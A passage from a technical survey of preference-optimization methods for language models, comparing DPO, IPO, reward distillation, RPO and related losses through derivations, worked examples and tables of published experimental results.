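| 0 | 0.69 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.443 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.751 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.903 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | below 0.0001 | 0.987 |

The preferred response gains probability at first and then loses nearly all of it, while the policy ends up repeating "good". Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability, here $e^{-\tau}$, shrinks with every step. The lost probability goes to strings that repeat the word that most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one.

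If "good good" had beaten "bad bad", the winner's probability would have approached 1. The damage is worst when the two responses share most of their words. Early stopping is an awkward remedy because stopping soon enough to protect similar pairs leaves dissimilar ones underfitted. A real language model can learn to write "film" after "good", so the example shows how the damage can happen, but not how often it does.

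### Finite targets

Under distillation, the loser's probability has a finite target. For a given probability of the winner, Proposition 6 of Fisch and colleagues puts the best value for the loser at

$$\pi(y_l\mid x)=\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\,e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta},$$

unless that would push the total above 1. If a teacher scores "good film" two points above "bad film", training stops at $\tau=1$, where the winner's probability is 0.163.

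With a gap of four points it stops at $\tau=2$, and the winner is slightly less likely than before training. A finite target limits the damage but doesn't guarantee that the winner becomes more likely. In the example with W, L and N, a policy that gives W probability 0.001 and L probability 0.000135 matches a teacher's gap of 2, and only pairs that include N rule it out. Fisch and colleagues found that an extra KL penalty made the probabilities of the training responses, including the winners, fall less under both DPO and distillation. This suggests that distillation on the original pairs doesn't fully solve the problem.

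IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, gets a finite target without a teacher. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, DPO in effect converts the probability $p$ that one response beats another into $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is infinite at $p=1$. IPO uses $p$ itself, hence the "identity" in its name. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the result as RLHF with an unusual reward: the average probability that a response beats one drawn from the reference policy. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so even unanimous preferences can't justify a log-ratio gap larger than $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ now stands for IPO's KL coefficient. On labeled pairs the loss becomes

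$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues saw the learned reward function as an important source of regularization, which DPO loses by removing the function. They proposed IPO as a replacement for DPO, and in a small synthetic experiment it avoided the overfitting that DPO showed.

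The target has the same size, $1/(2\tau)$, for every label. If ten people label a pair and split seven to three, the three dissenting labels have targets of the opposite sign, so the average target is $0.2/\tau$. But if each pair has only one label, the target is $1/(2\tau)$ whether the preferred response is slightly better or vastly better.

Fisch and colleagues give an example with three responses in which IPO's constant target makes the best response less likely after it wins another comparison. Suppose the reference policy gives all three equal probability, labelers prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ and $y_3$ to $y_2$, and IPO's target gap is 1. IPO can fit both pairs exactly, with a gap of 2 between $y_3$ and $y_1$, and $y_3$ gets a probability of 0.67. Now suppose a labeler also prefers $y_3$ to $y_1$, as the first two preferences would suggest. IPO's target for this pair is also 1, but no three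 numbers are all exactly 1 apart. The least-squares compromise puts neighbors 2/3 apart and the outer two 4/3 apart, and the probability of $y_3$ drops to 0.56.

A teacher avoids the contradiction because it gives each response one score, so the gaps between scores are always consistent with each other. If it scores the three responses 0, 1 and 2, the third pair's target is 2, which is the sum of the other two gaps, so the exact fit doesn't change.

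A drawback of finite targets is that a student can match every gap and still rarely produce the better response if the reference policy rarely produces it, as an earlier example showed. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the corresponding result for IPO, which can reach zero loss on a pair while the rejected response remains more likely. DPO's unbounded target would eventually overturn any such ranking in principle, but training may not get that far, because the pair's weight in the update shrinks as the preferred response catches up. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, the weight at $\beta=1$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01 by the time the two are equally likely.

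Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude from cases like this in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the responses people prefer more probability than the ones they reject. That seems too strong, since the algebra behind DPO holds for any reference policy that gives every response some probability. But they are right that a falling DPO loss doesn't show that the policy now gives the better response more probability than the worse one.

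### Ranking unfamiliar responses

Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model. Lin and colleagues trained a DPO model and an explicit reward model from each of three language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B), training separately on each of three preference datasets. They measured how often each trained model gave the preferred response the higher score, both on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

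Implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. Across the nine combinations of model and training set, average accuracy was 76.7% for the implicit rewards and 76.6% for the explicit ones, and the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the individual comparisons. On the other datasets, the averages were 63.5% and 66.3%, and the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time. For example, when Gemma-7B was trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human-labeled assistant dialogues, its implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit model on familiar data but 2 points less accurate on the other datasets.

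The other datasets differ in their prompts, their responses and their labelers, so Lin and colleagues also varied one thing at a time. In one test they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated on summaries of news articles that the same labelers had judged. In another they kept the prompts and took the responses from a different model. Explicit rewards did better in both. The main exception in other tests was Gemma-2B trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Its implicit reward was about a point more accurate than its explicit reward on two of the other datasets and almost 4 points more accurate on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

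A few percentage points of ranking accuracy can matter when the rankings are used for further training. Lin and colleagues took a Gemma-2B policy trained with DPO, sampled eight responses per prompt, labeled the highest-scoring one as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, and ran DPO again. After two such rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with scores from the explicit reward model, and to 11.1% with scores from the implicit reward. The experiment tested only one small model. Because it used only the order of the scores, it supports having a separate scorer more than it supports any particular loss.

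### Wording and meaning

Razin and colleagues, whose comparison of the two kinds of reward model came up earlier, trace the difference to the way each one computes a score. An explicit model applies a set of weights to the network's hidden representation of the whole response, a list of numbers that tends to reflect meaning. If those representations stay fixed, one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response $\bar y$ in proportion to

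$$\big\langle h(\bar y),\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the representation and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A response that resembles the winner more than the loser gains, even if it has no words in common with either.

An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose every response is a single token and training changes only the network's output layer, which has one set of weights per token. The normalizing constant cancels when the loser's implicit reward is subtracted from the winner's, so training changes only the weights of tokens that appear as responses in the data. For any two other tokens, the difference in implicit reward stays at zero however long training lasts, and the model's accuracy at ranking them stays at 50%.

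With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than guessing. Next-token probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of one way to begin an agreeing answer takes probability away from other ways of agreeing. Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses as winners and four disagreeing ones as losers, then trained explicit and implicit reward models from language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

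The gap was smaller on realistic data. The next table shows accuracies averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In each half of the table, the middle rows show accuracy on responses that are similar to the training data in substance but worded differently.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
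| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues checked two other differences that might explain the gap. An implicit reward also uses the representations of unfinished responses, and it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. Neither accounted for the gap.

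The ten-point difference on the chat dataset is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues used the same dataset, UltraFeedback, and found differences of under 3 points for the Gemma models and none for Mistral-7B. They had tuned the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of passes through the data, so part of the ten-point difference may come from the training setup. The token explanation also doesn't cover the third row, where the implicit models were ten points better, and Razin and colleagues don't explain that result. It is a good reason to test a teacher on the kind of prompts the student will see, instead of assuming that a separate model is more accurate.

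### Does a teacher trained on the same labels add anything?

If the teacher starts from the same pretrained model as the student and learns from the same labels, it can't add any information about people's preferences beyond what the labels already make available to DPO.

The objection has merit, and it also applies to the finite targets. A reward model normally trains on the Bradley-Terry loss, which has no finite minimum on pairs labeled only once either. Fisch and colleagues correctly point out that any teacher with real-valued scores implies a preference probability strictly between 0 and 1, but the gap between two scores can still be very large. Regularization keeps the teacher's gaps moderate. It includes anything in training that favors smaller or simpler solutions, such as stopping after one pass through the data or penalizing large scores.

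Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$ to the loss on one labeled pair gives an optimal gap $\Delta$ of 1.6 when $\lambda=0.1$ and 3.4 when $\lambda=0.01$. The label only determines which response is ahead, so the size of the gap depends on the penalty. If every response had its own parameter, every pair would get the same gap and the teacher would do no more than IPO. Fisch and colleagues analyze a version of DPO with an added KL penalty, which also has a finite optimum with a constant log-ratio gap, so a developer who only wants a finite target can get one without a teacher.

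The teacher's inductive bias, its tendency to treat some responses as alike, can let it estimate how strong a preference is by pooling similar pairs, even though no single label contains this information. Suppose labelers compare 100 pairs of summaries, once each, and only one summary in each pair mentions the main event. They prefer that summary in 90 pairs. A reward model that scores summaries on this feature alone learns a gap of $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If labelers prefer a second feature, such as a formal tone, in only 60 of 100 pairs, its gap is about 0.4. The teacher can then give a pair a small gap, or even score the rejected response higher when the label goes against the general pattern.

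A policy trained with DPO shares parameters between responses, so it also pools evidence across them. The results of Razin and colleagues suggest that it pools more across responses with similar wording, while an explicit reward model pools more across responses with similar meaning. The two can therefore learn different things from the same labels, and the explicit model is often, but not always, more accurate.

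The distilled student is still an implicit reward model, however, and the squared loss does not make it generalize by meaning. It benefits from the teacher only through the responses the teacher scores. Scoring paraphrases or fresh samples from the policy gives the student judgments that are not in the original labels, while scoring only the original pairs adds much less. When Fisch and colleagues scored only the original pairs in a dataset of helpful dialogues with no deliberate bias, the distilled policy and the DPO policy each won 48.2% of their comparisons and tied the rest. Distillation clearly outperformed DPO in their experiments with length-biased preferences, a harder case discussed later.

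Neither regularization nor inductive bias can correct a consistent error in the labels. If labelers reward confident phrasing regardless of accuracy, pooling their judgments makes the teacher favor confidence more strongly and more consistently. A teacher can add outside information if it was trained on more labels or built from a better pretrained model, and this may well be the best practical reason to use one. The gain then comes from the extra data or the better model. To attribute a gain to distillation itself, an experiment has to run DPO on the same labels as the teacher and start the teacher from the same model as the student.

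## Choosing the loss, the score scale and the responses

Squared error is one of several ways to measure how far the student's reward gap is from the teacher's. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduced reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), a loss that lets the user choose the measure. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that DPO, IPO and distillation are special cases of RPO, and used RPO to compare them under controlled conditions.

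Write $a$ for the student's implicit reward gap and $b$ for the teacher's gap times a positive number $\eta$:

$$a=\hat r_\pi(x,y_1)-\hat r_\pi(x,y_2),\qquad b=\eta\,\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

RPO minimizes the average of a distance $D[a\,\|\,b]$ over the training pairs. One option is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$. Another is to convert both gaps into win probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula and take the KL divergence between them:

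$$D_{\text{KL}}[a\,\|\,b]=\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)}+\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}.$$

This KL distance compares two predictions about one pair of responses, whereas the KL penalty in the RLHF objective compares two policies.

### Familiar losses as special cases

DPO is equivalent to distilling with the KL distance from a teacher that is completely certain of every label. As the target $b$ goes to infinity, $\sigma(b)$ approaches 1, the second term of the KL distance vanishes and the first becomes $-\log\sigma(a)$, which is DPO's loss when $y_1$ won the comparison.

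Label-smoothed DPO assumes that each label is correct only with probability $c$, and minimizes

$$-c\log\sigma(a)-(1-c)\log\sigma(-a).$$

Setting $b=\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ makes $\sigma(b)=c$, and the KL distance then differs from this loss only by a constant. With $c=0.9$, every pair has a target gap of 2.2.

IPO uses the squared distance with the target fixed at $b=\tfrac12$. Since $a$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio gap, this matches IPO's target of $1/(2\tau)$ for the log-ratio gap, with $\tau=\beta$. The distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues replaces the fixed ½ with the teacher's gap. The Nemotron team also used the teacher's gap as the target, but with the KL distance.

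Both distances are zero only when $a=b$, so the proof that an exact fit gives the optimal policy also works for the KL distance. The choice of distance affects the result only if the student can't match every gap or training stops before it does, but in practice at least one of these is nearly always true.

### Extreme gaps

The next table compares the two distances on four pairs. "Pull" is the size of the loss's slope with respect to the student's gap, and it determines how strongly the pair affects an update.

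| Student's gap | Target gap | Half squared error | Pull | KL distance | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.52 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 20 | 200 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The student's gap is off by 4 in each of the first two rows, so the squared error is the same, but the errors in win probability are very different. In the first row, the teacher's gap of 8 predicts that the first response wins 99.97% of the time and the student's gap of 4 predicts 98.2%, so the student is almost right. In the second row, the teacher predicts 88% and the student predicts 12%, so the student ranks the responses in the wrong order. The KL distance is over 90 times as large in the second row.

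This matters when a teacher occasionally gives an extreme score. At the start of training, one pair with a target of 20 adds as much to the squared loss as 100 pairs with a target of 2. Under the KL distance, it adds about as much as two of them, and its gradient with respect to the student's reward difference never exceeds 1 in size. The KL distance therefore limits the damage from a mistaken extreme score, but a teacher that confidently prefers the worse response still trains the student to prefer it.

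This protection is a drawback when the teacher is right. If the target gap is 8 and the student stops at 4, then at $\beta=1$ the worse response is about 55 times as likely, relative to the better one, as the teacher's scores imply. This makes little difference if the worse response is merely dull, but if it is dangerous, the missing 55-fold reduction may be the most useful part of the teacher's signal.

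### The score multiplier

The multiplier $\eta$ stretches the teacher's scores before the comparison. When the student matches every gap, $\beta$ times its log-ratio gap equals $\eta$ times the teacher's gap, so

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(\eta/\beta)\,r(x,y)}.$$

Only the ratio $\eta/\beta$ appears. Training with $\beta=0.01$ and $\eta=1$ has the same optimum as training with $\beta=0.1$ and $\eta=10$.

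For the squared distance, the two settings are almost interchangeable during training as well. Multiplying both $\beta$ and $\eta$ by ten multiplies the loss by 100 everywhere. Sun and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so they fixed $\eta$ at 1 and tuned only $\beta$.

The KL distance does depend on the overall scale, because the sigmoid is nearly straight around zero and flat far from it. If $\beta$ and $\eta$ were both ten times smaller, the gaps in the first two rows of the table would be 0.4 against 0.8 and −0.2 against 0.2. The KL distance for the second row, where the order is wrong, would then be only 1.1 times that for the first. At small scales the KL distance is close to $(a-b)^2/8$, an ordinary squared error. At large scales most targets lie on the flat part of the sigmoid, and the loss resembles DPO's until the student's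 gap is also large.

When a teacher's scores span a narrow range, the KL distance therefore behaves much like squared error unless the multiplier $\eta$ is large. A score gap of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% chance of winning with $\eta=1$ and a 99.8% chance with $\eta=30$. Sun and colleagues searched values of $\eta$ from 1 to 100 in their offline runs. At the upper end, a student trained with the KL distance in effect learns mostly from the order of the responses.

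### Several responses and fresh responses

A teacher can score any number $K$ of responses to a prompt, and RPO can use them all at once. For the squared distance, Sun and colleagues take each response's reward and subtract the average reward of the other $K-1$, which removes the unknown constant $\beta\log Z(x)$. They do this for both the student and the teacher, then sum the squared differences between the two. This sum is proportional to the distillation loss summed over every pair of the $K$ responses. For the KL distance, they turn each model's $K$ rewards into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the rewards and rescales them to sum to one, and compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's.

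The responses can also be fresh samples from the current policy. With the squared distance, this online version is the same algorithm as REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning method simpler than PPO. To see why, define the penalized reward of response $k$ as

$$d_k=\eta\,r(x,y_k)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)}.$$

This is the teacher's reward minus the student's implicit reward, so the squared loss is $\tfrac12\sum_k\big(d_k-\bar d_{-k}\big)^2$, where $\bar d_{-k}$ is the average over the other responses. Gradient descent on it moves the parameters in the direction

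$$\frac{\beta K}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(d_k-\bar d_{-k}\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_k\mid x).$$

At $\eta=1$, RLOO makes the same update up to a constant factor. It raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to how far its penalized reward exceeds the average of the others. This equivalence requires fresh samples, because with stored responses the formula still describes a regression but no longer estimates the gradient of the RLHF objective.

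The KL distance changes only the weights. Each response's weight becomes the teacher's softmax probability minus the student's, instead of $d_k-\bar d_{-k}$. In the earlier example, the teacher scored A, B and C at 1, 2 and 0. The next table gives the weights at the start of training, when all the implicit rewards are zero, for these scores and for the same scores with B's changed to 20.

| Teacher's scores for A, B, C | Squared distance (RLOO) | KL distance |
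|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1.5, −1.5 | −0.09, 0.33, −0.24 |
| 1, 20, 0 | −9, 19.5, −10.5 | −0.33, 0.67, −0.33 |

One extreme score makes RLOO's update many times larger, whereas the KL weights stay between −1 and 1. RPO can't reproduce PPO because RPO assigns credit to whole responses, while PPO assigns it to individual tokens.

### A test with a flawless teacher

Comparisons between losses usually mix up how well a loss optimizes the teacher's scores with how well those scores reflect what a benchmark measures. Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss by treating one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the ground truth and using it to score both the training responses and the trained models' answers.

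The students were Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned them on 100,000 answers that a larger model gave to prompts from lmsys-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then sampled several responses from each supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model to 120,000 other prompts from the collection and had the judge score them. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response, as the winner, with a random one, as the loser. The main measure was how often the judge scored the trained model's answer above the SFT model's on 1,024 held-out prompts.

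The comparison included two other published losses. SimPO replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token, so it needs no reference policy. KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad.

| Loss | Responses | 8B win rate | 70B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Offline, 2 per prompt | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | Offline, 2 per prompt | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| KTO | Offline, 2 per prompt | 65.8% | 68.9% |
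| KL distance | Offline, 2 per prompt | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| KL distance | Offline, 4 per prompt | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Squared distance | Offline, 2 per prompt | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| Squared distance | Offline, 4 per prompt | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| KL distance | Online, 4 per prompt | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Squared distance (RLOO) | Online, 4 per prompt | 77.9% | 78.5% |

Each 8B figure is the average of three runs, mostly with a margin of error of one or two points, and each 70B figure comes from a single run. DPO's lead over the KL distance is therefore too small to be strong evidence that DPO is better, but its lead over the squared distance is 7 to 10 points. Prompts from AlpacaEval gave similar results. Using four responses instead of two made no consistent difference.

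In the offline experiments, the size of the teacher's score gaps did not help. The teacher was perfect, yet a student that saw its scores did no better than one that saw only which response had won. The design of the experiment probably explains much of this. The judge produced every label, so there were no mistaken labels for the scores to correct. Sun and colleagues also saved the model every 50 steps and kept the version that the judge scored highest on validation prompts. Early stopping guided by the ground truth protects DPO from the unbounded targets that distillation is supposed to fix, but it isn't available to a developer who has only human labels.

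### Why the squared distance trailed

Extreme gaps between the teacher's scores are a plausible cause. Each pair matches the best of several responses with a random one, so the gaps probably range from almost nothing to very large, and the largest dominate a squared loss. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, which they could have done by clipping the gaps, for example.

The range of settings tested may matter as much. In the offline runs with the squared distance, $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 down to 0.003 with $\eta=1$, so $\eta/\beta$ was at most about 333. With the KL distance, the search allowed ratios from 100 to 100,000. A larger ratio lets the policy move further from the reference, and the win rate doesn't penalize that movement, so the higher ratios gave the KL distance more opportunity to score well.

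The online runs fit this explanation. For the 8B model, the search lowered $\beta$ for the squared distance to 0.0001, and the squared distance finished within a point of the KL distance. For the 70B model, the search lowered $\beta$ only to 0.001, and the squared distance finished 7 points behind. But several of the 70B runs with the squared distance crashed during training, which suggests that large updates are a separate problem.

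Value-based calibration and REBEL both use squared error and both beat comparable versions of DPO, so squared error itself is probably not the problem. A developer who wants to use it should probably standardize or clip the scores and search a wide range of $\beta$ before concluding that it doesn't work.

### Fresh responses and repeated rounds

Online training beat offline training for both distances and both model sizes, by about 8 points with the KL distance. The 70B model needed at most 250 online updates of 64 prompts each, or 13% of the prompts used offline. However, generating responses during training is slow.

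The likely reason is that the offline pairs don't cover the responses the student produces once it has changed. In online training, the teacher scores the student's current responses, so a fault gets a low score soon after it appears.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to repeat offline training in rounds, updating the reference policy and the responses each time, much as REBEL does. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds with the 70B model and the KL distance.

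| Win rate on held-out prompts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 75.9% | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| Online | 85.7% | 88.3% | 90.1% |

The offline version had caught up by the third round. DPO also improved, from 68.0% to 83.0% over three rounds with the 8B model. The offline runs added 100,000 new prompts in the second round and another 50,000 in the third, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. The new prompts may also explain why these runs kept improving, while REBEL's later rounds, which reused the same prompts, sometimes made the model worse.

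Sun and colleagues recommend repeated online training with the KL distance when a strong reward model or an automatic checker is available. However, all these gains are for the case where the teacher is also the judge, and they shrink drastically when the teacher is a reward model trained on the preference pairs.

### Combining scores with labels

A developer who has both preference labels and a teacher's scores can train on both. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, give a theoretical reason for doing so. Labels carry little information about the size of large reward gaps. The worse response wins about one comparison in 400 at a gap of 6 and about one in 3,000 at a gap of 8, so telling the two gaps apart takes thousands of labels but only one accurate score. The known guarantee for DPO reflects this difficulty, since the number of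 labels it requires grows more than 50-fold with each extra point in the range of possible rewards. Viano and colleagues prove guarantees without this exponential growth for methods that also use scores, provided the scores are accurate enough.

One of their methods, ML-RDPO, adds the DPO loss to the distillation loss. With $\Delta$ for the teacher's gap in favor of the labeled winner, the loss on a pair is

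$$-\log\sigma(a)+\frac{(\Delta-a)^2}{2V},$$

where $V$ is the assumed variance of the teacher's errors. If the teacher scores the labeled winner two points below the loser, the best gap for the student is −1.23 when $V=1$ and 0.90 when $V=10$. The student sides with the teacher when it trusts the scores and with the label when it doesn't. The two terms can also use different pairs, so the labels and scores need not cover the same responses.

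Their other main method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the teacher's gap inside DPO's sigmoid:

$$-\log\sigma\left(a-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\right).$$

Rearranging the terms shows that this is ordinary DPO with $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta_1}$, normalized, as the reference policy. Perfect distillation with coefficient $\beta_1$ would produce the same policy. RDPO therefore adjusts the distilled policy to fit the labels without having to train the distilled policy first.

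Viano and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured win rates against the starting models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. They chose $\beta_1$ and $V$ by trying five values of each on one of the three models. On average, RDPO did best and ML-RDPO second best, ahead of DPO, IPO, SimPO, RPO and distillation alone. RDPO's loss still has no finite minimum on a pair with one label, so finite targets can't be the whole reason for its success.

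### Teacher gaps as weights

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, uses the teacher's gap to decide how much each label counts. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference pairs. It then multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

$$w(h)=\frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)},$$

where $h$ is the reward model's gap in favor of the labeled winner. The coefficient $c$ depends on the size of the gap. It is above 1 for small gaps, equals 1 at a threshold $\tau$ and is below 1 for larger gaps.

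When there are many labels, the weights act as a target for the student's gap. If the reward model is right, the first response in a pair wins with probability $\sigma(h)$. Multiplying by the weight turns this into $\sigma(ch)$, and the same happens for the second response, so the student's best gap becomes $ch$ instead of $h$. With $h=0.5$ and $c=4$, the target rises from 0.5 to 2.

Most pairs have only one label, though, so no weight can make the best gap finite for them. The weights then change only how much each label counts. In the same example, a label that agrees with the reward model has a weight of 1.41 and one that disagrees has a weight of 0.32. On close pairs, MADPO therefore works partly as a filter against labels to which the reward model assigns a low probability.

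Large gaps need an exception because a label that contradicts the reward model can get a very large weight, such as 355 when $h=8$ and $c=0.25$. Rho sets the weight to 1 whenever a label contradicts the reward model by $\tau$ or more. In a stress test with 30% of the training labels deliberately reversed, the gradients stayed stable with this cap and spiked without it. The cap also removes most of the intended restraint on easy pairs. In this example, the student's best gap falls from 8 to 7.87 with the cap, but would fall to 2 without it. With the cap, the reduction is less than $\log 2$ (about 0.69) for any gap beyond $\tau$.

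In Rho's experiments, most of the benefit also came from amplifying small gaps. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on about 98,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The next table gives the win rate minus the loss rate against the untrained model, across five sampling temperatures.

| Method | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42.0 to 44.9 points |
| MADPO, only restraining large gaps | 48.3 to 52.4 points |
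| MADPO, only amplifying small gaps | 80.0 to 83.0 points |

The full method beat DPO by 31 to 35 points in direct comparisons, but it beat β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch, by only 2 to 11 points. Rho points out that amplifying small gaps resembles lowering $\beta$. The search for $\beta$ covered only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, so DPO with a smaller $\beta$ might have closed some of the distance. Rho tested one model on one task and didn't include distillation, so the experiments don't show whether a teacher's gaps are more useful as weights or as targets.

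### Released models

NVIDIA used RPO to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, which it released in 2024. The team first tried DPO and found that it lowered the probabilities of both winning and losing responses, even when the winning ones were good. It also trained the model to avoid some losing responses that were only slightly worse than the winning ones. Adding a small supervised loss on the winning responses helped.

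The team then ran three rounds of RPO with the KL distance and $\eta=1$, starting from the DPO model and using the latest policy as the reference each time. The teacher was NVIDIA's reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which had also ranked most of the preference pairs.

| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
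| GSM8K (mathematics) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The IFEval gain is large, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. RPO used 300,000 examples with a looser filter on the winning responses, while DPO used 160,000, and nobody ran further rounds of DPO on the larger set for comparison.

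*Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a later NVIDIA family whose training method varied with model size. The smallest model, Nano, had two rounds of offline RPO on its own responses, first for control over its reasoning mode and then for instruction following. Super, with 49 billion parameters, had two rounds of online RPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the teacher. Super's Arena-Hard score rose from 69.1 to 88.1, and its scores on all the other benchmarks the team used improved except IFEval.

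For Super, the team set $\beta$ to 0.00001 and $\eta$ to 3. With a ratio of 300,000, a gap of 0.1 between the teacher's scores for two responses becomes a target log-ratio gap of 30,000, which no useful policy would reach. The student's implicit reward stays close to zero, so the teacher's scores alone determine nearly every update. The limit of 500 steps per round keeps the policy from moving too far, which is usually the role of the KL penalty. This is closer to reinforcement learning with almost no penalty than to fitting one reward to another. For Ultra, the largest model in the family at 253 billion parameters, the team replaced RPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that standardizes the scores within each group of responses.

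## Noise and bias in the teacher's scores

A distilled student reproduces its teacher's reward gaps whether or not they are right. The harm an error does depends on whether it is repeatable, meaning it is the same each time the teacher scores the same response, or fresh noise, which varies between scorings and averages to zero.

### Noise that averages out

Fresh noise is common when the scores come from people, or from a language model that rates responses with some randomness in its output. Such a judge might give the same answer a 7, then an 8, then a 6. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The target gap for a pair is then the true gap $\Delta$ plus the difference between two errors, $\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2$, which has variance $2s^2$. If the student's gap is $a$, the expected squared error is

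$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta+\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2-a)^2\big]=(\Delta-a)^2+2s^2.$$

The cross term vanishes because the errors average to zero, so the best choice is still $a=\Delta$. In general, the best least-squares fit is the conditional mean, which here is the average target for the pair.

The $2s^2$ term does not depend on the student, so it sets a floor on the loss. With $s=0.5$ the floor is 0.5, and a training loss of 0.1 would mean the student had memorized the noise in individual scores. A training loss slightly below the floor is normal. In a linear regression with $p$ parameters and $n$ independent pairs, the expected training loss is $2s^2(1-p/n)$, because each parameter fits a little of the noise. A large language model could reach zero training loss.

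Memorization is a risk in distillation because the usual procedure scores each response once and stores the result. The student then trains on the same error in every pass through the data, and a memorized error affects the policy like any other part of the score. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.5 multiplies a response's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. Averaging $m$ independent scores per response lowers the floor to $2s^2/m$ but requires $m$ times as many scoring runs. Scoring more responses once each also helps, as long as the student assigns similar implicit rewards to similar responses.

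The KL distance from the previous section handles noise differently, because it fits the average win probability instead of the average gap. Suppose the target gap for a pair is 0 half the time and 4 half the time. Squared error gives a gap of 2, while the KL distance gives only 1.05, the gap that corresponds to the average win probability of 74%. Noise therefore makes a student trained with the KL distance learn gaps that are too small for pairs with a clear winner.

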